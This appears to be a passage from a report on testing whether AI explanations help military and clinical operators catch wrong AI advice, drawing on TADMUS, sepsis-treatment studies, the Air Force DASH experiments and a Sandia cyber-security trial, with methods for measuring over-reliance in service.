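A crew can change the value of an explanation in ways that a test of single operators would miss. Suppose an operator accepts 40% of wrong labels when the AI gives only advice and 30% when it also gives reasons, and her commander stops half of those mistakes before anyone fires. The crew then acts on 20% of wrong labels without reasons and 15% with them, so the benefit of the reasons falls from 10 percentage points to 5. If the reasons also reassure the commander, so that he stops only a third of the mistakes when they are given, the crew acts on 20% either way.

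The tester should write down in advance what result permits the next step. For the air-defence aid, the rules might be as follows.

| After | Go on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop task | People with enough time catch more wrong labels with the reasons than without | They can't find the mistakes even when they try |
| Part-task simulator | At the service deadline and radio load, over-reliance falls by ten points, total wrong decisions fall and the delay stays within two seconds | The benefit disappears under load, or missed radio calls cost more than it is worth |
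| Full crew simulator | The crew fires on fewer friendly aircraft and lets no more hostile ones through | The commander already catches the same mistakes, or stops checking |
| Live exercise | Operators look at the reasons and respond about as they did in the simulator | The reasons arrive late, or crews turn them off |
| Monitored use | Accepted errors stay below an agreed limit | They exceed it, or a software update changes the reasons |

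When a tool fails in a later setting, testers should usually return it to an earlier one, where they can isolate the cause. If crews in an exercise ignore the reasons the tool gives, a part-task test can show whether glare, radio traffic or the position of the text is responsible.

### Why looking real matters less

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real job. Replica consoles and battle noise make it look and sound more realistic, but a test of explanations depends more on whether operators face the same decisions, cues and demands on their time as they do on the job.

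If every hostile track in a simulator descends steeply and every airliner flies level, operators will soon learn to rely on descent alone, and an explanation that mentions descent will seem very effective. In service, descent is a less reliable cue, because airliners descend towards airports and some attacking drones fly level. Testers can avoid this problem by building tracks from radar recordings and checking that each cue accompanies hostile aircraft about as often in the simulator as in the recordings.

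A simulator can also make checking too easy. If it puts the transponder and route data on one large screen, an operator may check a label in one second instead of the eight she needs on her own equipment. The explanation then saves her little time, and the test will underestimate its benefit.

Testing experienced operators is an inexpensive way to check the simulator's realism. If, without the aid, they classify the simulated tracks no better than students do, the simulator probably lacks the cues they have learned to use on the job. The tester can also compare how often they look at the second screen in the simulator and on watch.

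### TADMUS, the navy's test after Vincennes

The closest precedent for the air-defence test comes from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme the US Navy set up after a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress had contributed to the *Vincennes* shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the aid the programme produced for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who together decide whether to engage a track.

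In earlier simulator sessions, these officers had confused track numbers, remembered climbing tracks as descending, and held on to a first judgement after new information had contradicted it. Crew members on the *Vincennes* had also reported the airliner as descending when it was climbing. In an analysis of how officers assessed situations, 87% of information exchanges involved matching what they saw to a familiar pattern, and 12% involved building a story to explain the evidence.

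The designers therefore built several displays. One plotted the track's height and distance over time, for recognition at a glance. Another, called "basis for assessment", supported slower reasoning by listing the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, the missing information, and the assumptions an officer would have to make. For example, to call a track a threat, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check.

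Eight expert teams tested the aid in a moderate-fidelity simulator. According to Kowalski, it reproduced six workstations from a cruiser's combat information centre. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks and little time, two with the aid and two with only their usual displays. The researchers balanced the order and gave each team training and two practice scenarios.

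| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified, against a list by five independent experts | Significantly more early and midway through a scenario, no difference late |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | Significantly more likely |
| Warning tracks or illuminating them with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |

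These results matter to a navy, and they come from people who did the job. But the experiment compared having all the displays with having none, so it can't show what the list of evidence contributed. Morrison and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test each display separately. Observers recorded officers attending to the aid in 66% of one-minute samples, mostly to the displays of track data, track history and planned responses. Officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, particularly when the data conflicted and they had time to read the list. These ratings are opinions, and the experiment did not count how many such attacks the list prevented.

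The reported test of sensor-data exchanges has 15 degrees of freedom, which implies 16 paired comparisons from only eight teams. Two comparisons from the same team are unlikely to be fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests.

One display in the tested version resembled a modern explanation of an AI's label. It used coloured squares to show how well a track's speed, height and other features fitted the profile of a known threat. Officers disliked it and did not use it as intended, and it was dropped from the next version. The designers might have kept it if they had relied on theory alone, because it was supposed to support the pattern matching that officers used most.

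A tester repeating the experiment could give every team the track history and vary only the list of evidence. The aid's threat assessment should also be wrong in some scenarios, because evidence against it would matter most then.

### Doctors and unsafe doses

Intensive-care researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. A group at Imperial College London that includes Paul Festor and Myura Nagendran has studied AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of 17,083 patients. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

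The group's studies follow much the same sequence as above. Before any deployment, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards and checked the system against them. An air-defence tester could likewise list outcomes no crew should risk, such as firing on an airliner on its published route, and search the aid's recorded output for them before recruiting anyone.

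*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* was the desktop step. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients drawn from a set of 24. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given, the AI's suggestion, or that suggestion with a simple display of the facts that had most influenced it. The AI's suggestion shifted their prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not shift them further. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not match how much the explanations influenced them. The study measured influence, so a tester can't tell from it whether doctors became better at rejecting bad doses.

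For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, the group moved to a hospital simulation suite. Nineteen doctors each assessed six patients, examining a mannequin while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. The nurse asked for a prescription for the next hour, which the doctor could revise after seeing the AI's recommended dose and four explanations. Some of the recommended doses were deliberately unsafe. Doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not spend appreciably more time on the accompanying explanations.

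If that pattern holds, doctors mostly recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge and did not turn to the explanations for help. However, the study had only 19 participants, and because all of them had explanations, it can't show how many unsafe doses doctors would have accepted without them.

The way the group defined an unsafe dose is useful for military decisions with no agreed best answer. Doctors disagree about the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis, but when the researchers tested the six cases on other doctors, 93% of the ratings agreed about which recommendations were safe. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* takes the same approach in a physical simulation, measuring how well clinicians spot unsafe advice because no accepted standard for an error exists. Commanders may likewise disagree about the best supply route yet agree that one option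 crosses a known minefield.

A larger experiment suggests that showing people less of a recommendation doesn't necessarily help them decide better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical-care doctors six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although following every recommendation would have achieved this only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

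All three groups had some form of advice, so the result doesn't show what doctors would have done without it. But it gives testers a reason to compare a TADMUS-style list of evidence with and without a recommendation. The test cases should also include hard ones, because a system that looked good across all patients gave mostly poor advice on these six decisions.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-publicised recent tests of AI advice with military crews. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies and an Air Force team have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. The first DASH took place in mid-2025, and the Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster without increasing errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster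 than humans can* (2025).

DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), crews worked first without machine help and then with it, and the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality. The software was about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

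The mistakes were hard to see. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some plans failed to account for factors such as the right sensor for the weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An operator might spot such an error at once if the plan came with a short reason to check, such as "needs clear sky; cloud base 600 metres".

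DASH 3 followed in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British crews. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the results for complete plans, known as courses of action.

| | People without AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The second row compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The conditions also favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that crews had an hour for unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces. They read about 20 pages of background beforehand and worked with unclassified stand-ins for the data they normally use. The company behind the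 best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could read it. These conditions are fair for testing what software can do in a novel crisis, but less useful for comparing it with a crew doing its usual work.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, a cue that had mattered two months earlier, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. A test of whether explanations help crews notice that a weapon is unsuited to cloud would need to include cloud in the scenario.

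The 97% figure also doesn't measure what a crew would do with the plans. If each plan has a 3% chance of being unworkable, and mistakes are independent, about 26% of ten-plan menus contain at least one unworkable plan, but scoring the plans can't show how many crews would choose it.

The published accounts compare people against software, or people working alone against people using software. None compares the same advice with and without reasons, so they provide no evidence about whether explanations help. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that her trust grew as she used the tools and that some of the output amounted to "80% solutions". It would be useful to know whether she and her colleagues could identify what was wrong or missing in that output.

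In May 2026 the Air Force linked several AI tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes how one tool identified objects, another matched forces to them and a third produced plans, each from a different company. A captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

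Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each of three tools is right 95% of the time and any error spoils the plan, about 86% of plans will be sound. An explanation of only the last step might justify the route and the weapon well even though the first tool misidentified the target. The test should therefore include errors at each step and record whether the crew finds where the error began.

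Another DASH took place in July 2026, with a member of the Space Force in charge of the operational crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free an operator's mental capacity. Her researchers were already collecting workload data, which means much of the equipment needed to test explanations is in place.

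Adding that test would require little new software. The Air Force Research Laboratory has built a program that lets tools from different companies exchange data, so organisers could run one tool in two versions. All crews would receive the same plans, a few of them flawed, and half the crews, chosen at random, would also see the tool's reasons for each plan. The organisers would score the plan each crew selected instead of every plan the software produced.

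### What a live exercise can measure

Live exercises rarely contain enough wrong AI advice to measure over-reliance. If three days of flying produced 300 tracks and the AI mislabeled 2% of them, a comparison of two displays would have only about three wrong labels per display.

An exercise can show whether crews behave as they did in the simulator. Suppose operators in the simulator looked at the AI's reasons for 70% of tracks and took nine seconds to decide. If they look at 65% and take ten seconds in the exercise, the simulator's results on over-reliance are more believable. If they look at only 20%, those results probably don't apply, even if the simulator included many wrong labels.

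Exercises also reveal practical problems. A slow network may deliver the label two seconds before the reasons, so operators decide without them. Sunlight may wash out the grey text. Tired operators on a night shift may stop opening explanations they opened readily during a one-hour session.

Exercise staff can obtain more wrong labels by inserting simulated tracks into the real radar picture, as airport security services insert false images of weapons into baggage X-rays. They must first disconnect the launchers, and they need a way to remove the simulated tracks at once if a real aircraft gets into difficulty. Operators will know that some tracks are simulated, so these have to move and flicker like real ones.

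### Official rules and the people to apply them

Military policy requires realistic testing in general terms. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for realistic operational tests and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024.

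A system that meets such a requirement still needs a test of reliance. A decision aid that only labels tracks may also fall outside rules written for weapons. The unit that buys it should therefore include the advice-only comparison and the limits on over-reliance in its own test plan.

The United States now has fewer independent reviewers of such plans. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The armed services conduct most of the tests themselves, and the office checks whether those tests are adequate.

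### Explanations in a working cyber-security team

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tried an explanation tool with analysts doing their normal jobs. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues studied a team of 11 who decided whether files flagged by software were malicious (*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*). A classifier labelled each file, and the new tool ranked the ten features that had most influenced the label. The researchers automatically recorded clicks, cursor movements and decisions, and replaced analysts' names with codes.

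The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days afterwards. Analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened the older explanation for two of the nine alerts promoted before the tool arrived, and the new one for two of the eight promoted afterwards.

The low use had several causes. The tool sat in a menu in a secondary program, while analysts made most decisions from a main dashboard. Some analysts had missed the training day. Most importantly, their job did not include checking why one classifier had reached its conclusion, because they could inspect the file itself and compare several other sources. Interviews with three people who maintained the classifier suggested that they had more use for explanations than the analysts did, though they wanted to know how confident the classifier was.

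The study supports the conclusion that these analysts had little use for this tool in this setting. It gives much weaker support to Nyre-Yu and colleagues' claim that explanations failed to improve the accuracy of decisions, because only two cases involved the new explanations and the published comparison measures agreement with the classifier, which could itself be wrong. With two openings in eight cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of use runs from about 3% to 65%.

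The analysis also concentrates on the 17 promoted alerts. If the classifier wrongly called a file harmless and an analyst agreed, that case would probably be among the other 2,817. Monitoring only the cases people act on will miss over-reliance that leads them to do nothing until harm has occurred.

Questionnaires worked less well than the automatic records. Only one analyst completed the survey on trust and satisfaction, because the others had no time. Response rates are unlikely to be better in combat.

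### Monitoring the aid in service

For each track, an air-defence unit should store the AI's label, the exact reasons shown on the screen, the software version, the operator's decision and the time she took. It should also record how many other tracks and radio calls she had. Without the wording of the reasons, a later reviewer can't tell whether they made the AI's mistake easier or harder to notice.

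The unit can still run an experiment if it introduces the explanations gradually. Suppose 12 posts already use the aid with labels only. No post has explanations in the first month, and each month after that, three posts chosen at random from those still without them receive them. Every post eventually gets the explanations, but in the meantime the tester can compare posts with and without them during the same month.

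Comparing posts that receive explanations with posts still waiting for them avoids the weakness of a before-and-after study like Sandia's. Suppose over-reliance was 50% in both groups in the first month, then fell to 40% in the posts that received explanations. If it also fell to 44% in the waiting posts, perhaps because the enemy changed tactics, only four of the ten percentage points are due to the explanations.

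Measuring over-reliance in service means finding wrong labels that nobody noticed. At an error rate of 2% and the acceptance rates used earlier, only about 1.3% of accepted labels are wrong. Reviewers would have to check nearly 3,900 randomly chosen accepted labels to find 50 mistakes. They can save work by checking suspicious tracks more often, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

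| Group of tracks | Number | Number reviewed | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and later data conflict with the label | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 80 |
| Accepted, with no sign of trouble | 9,000 | 450 | 2 | 40 |
| Rejected | 740 | 740 | 80 | 80 |

Operators accepted an estimated 120 of 200 wrong labels, so over-reliance is about 60%. This figure is uncertain because the middle row contains only two observed mistakes, each of which stands for 20. Chance alone could put the true number in that row between about 5 and 145, so over-reliance could be between 52% and 74%. Any extra time is therefore best spent reviewing more of the apparently untroubled tracks.

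Reviewers will never know for certain what some tracks were. A drone that crashed at sea may have been hostile or lost. Reviewers should count these tracks separately and calculate the result twice, once as if all the doubtful labels were right and once as if all were wrong. They should also judge each track without seeing the aid's reasons, which could influence reviewers as they did the operator.

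Near misses deserve a fuller review. If an aid wrongly labels a patrol "hostile" and the operator accepts the label, but a radio call from the patrol stops her from firing, the error does no harm but shows how a similar one could. The review should establish what the aid displayed, what she looked at and what prevented the shot. Crews will report more of these events if reviewers keep the reports out of disciplinary records. Random checks are still necessary because operators can't report mistakes they don't notice.

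The unit also needs a fixed set of recorded tracks, kept out of training, to replay through the aid after each software update. If 5% of the reasons change but the labels stay the same, an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the change. The new reasons may still change how operators rely on the aid, so the tester should repeat the part-task test before the update reaches every post.
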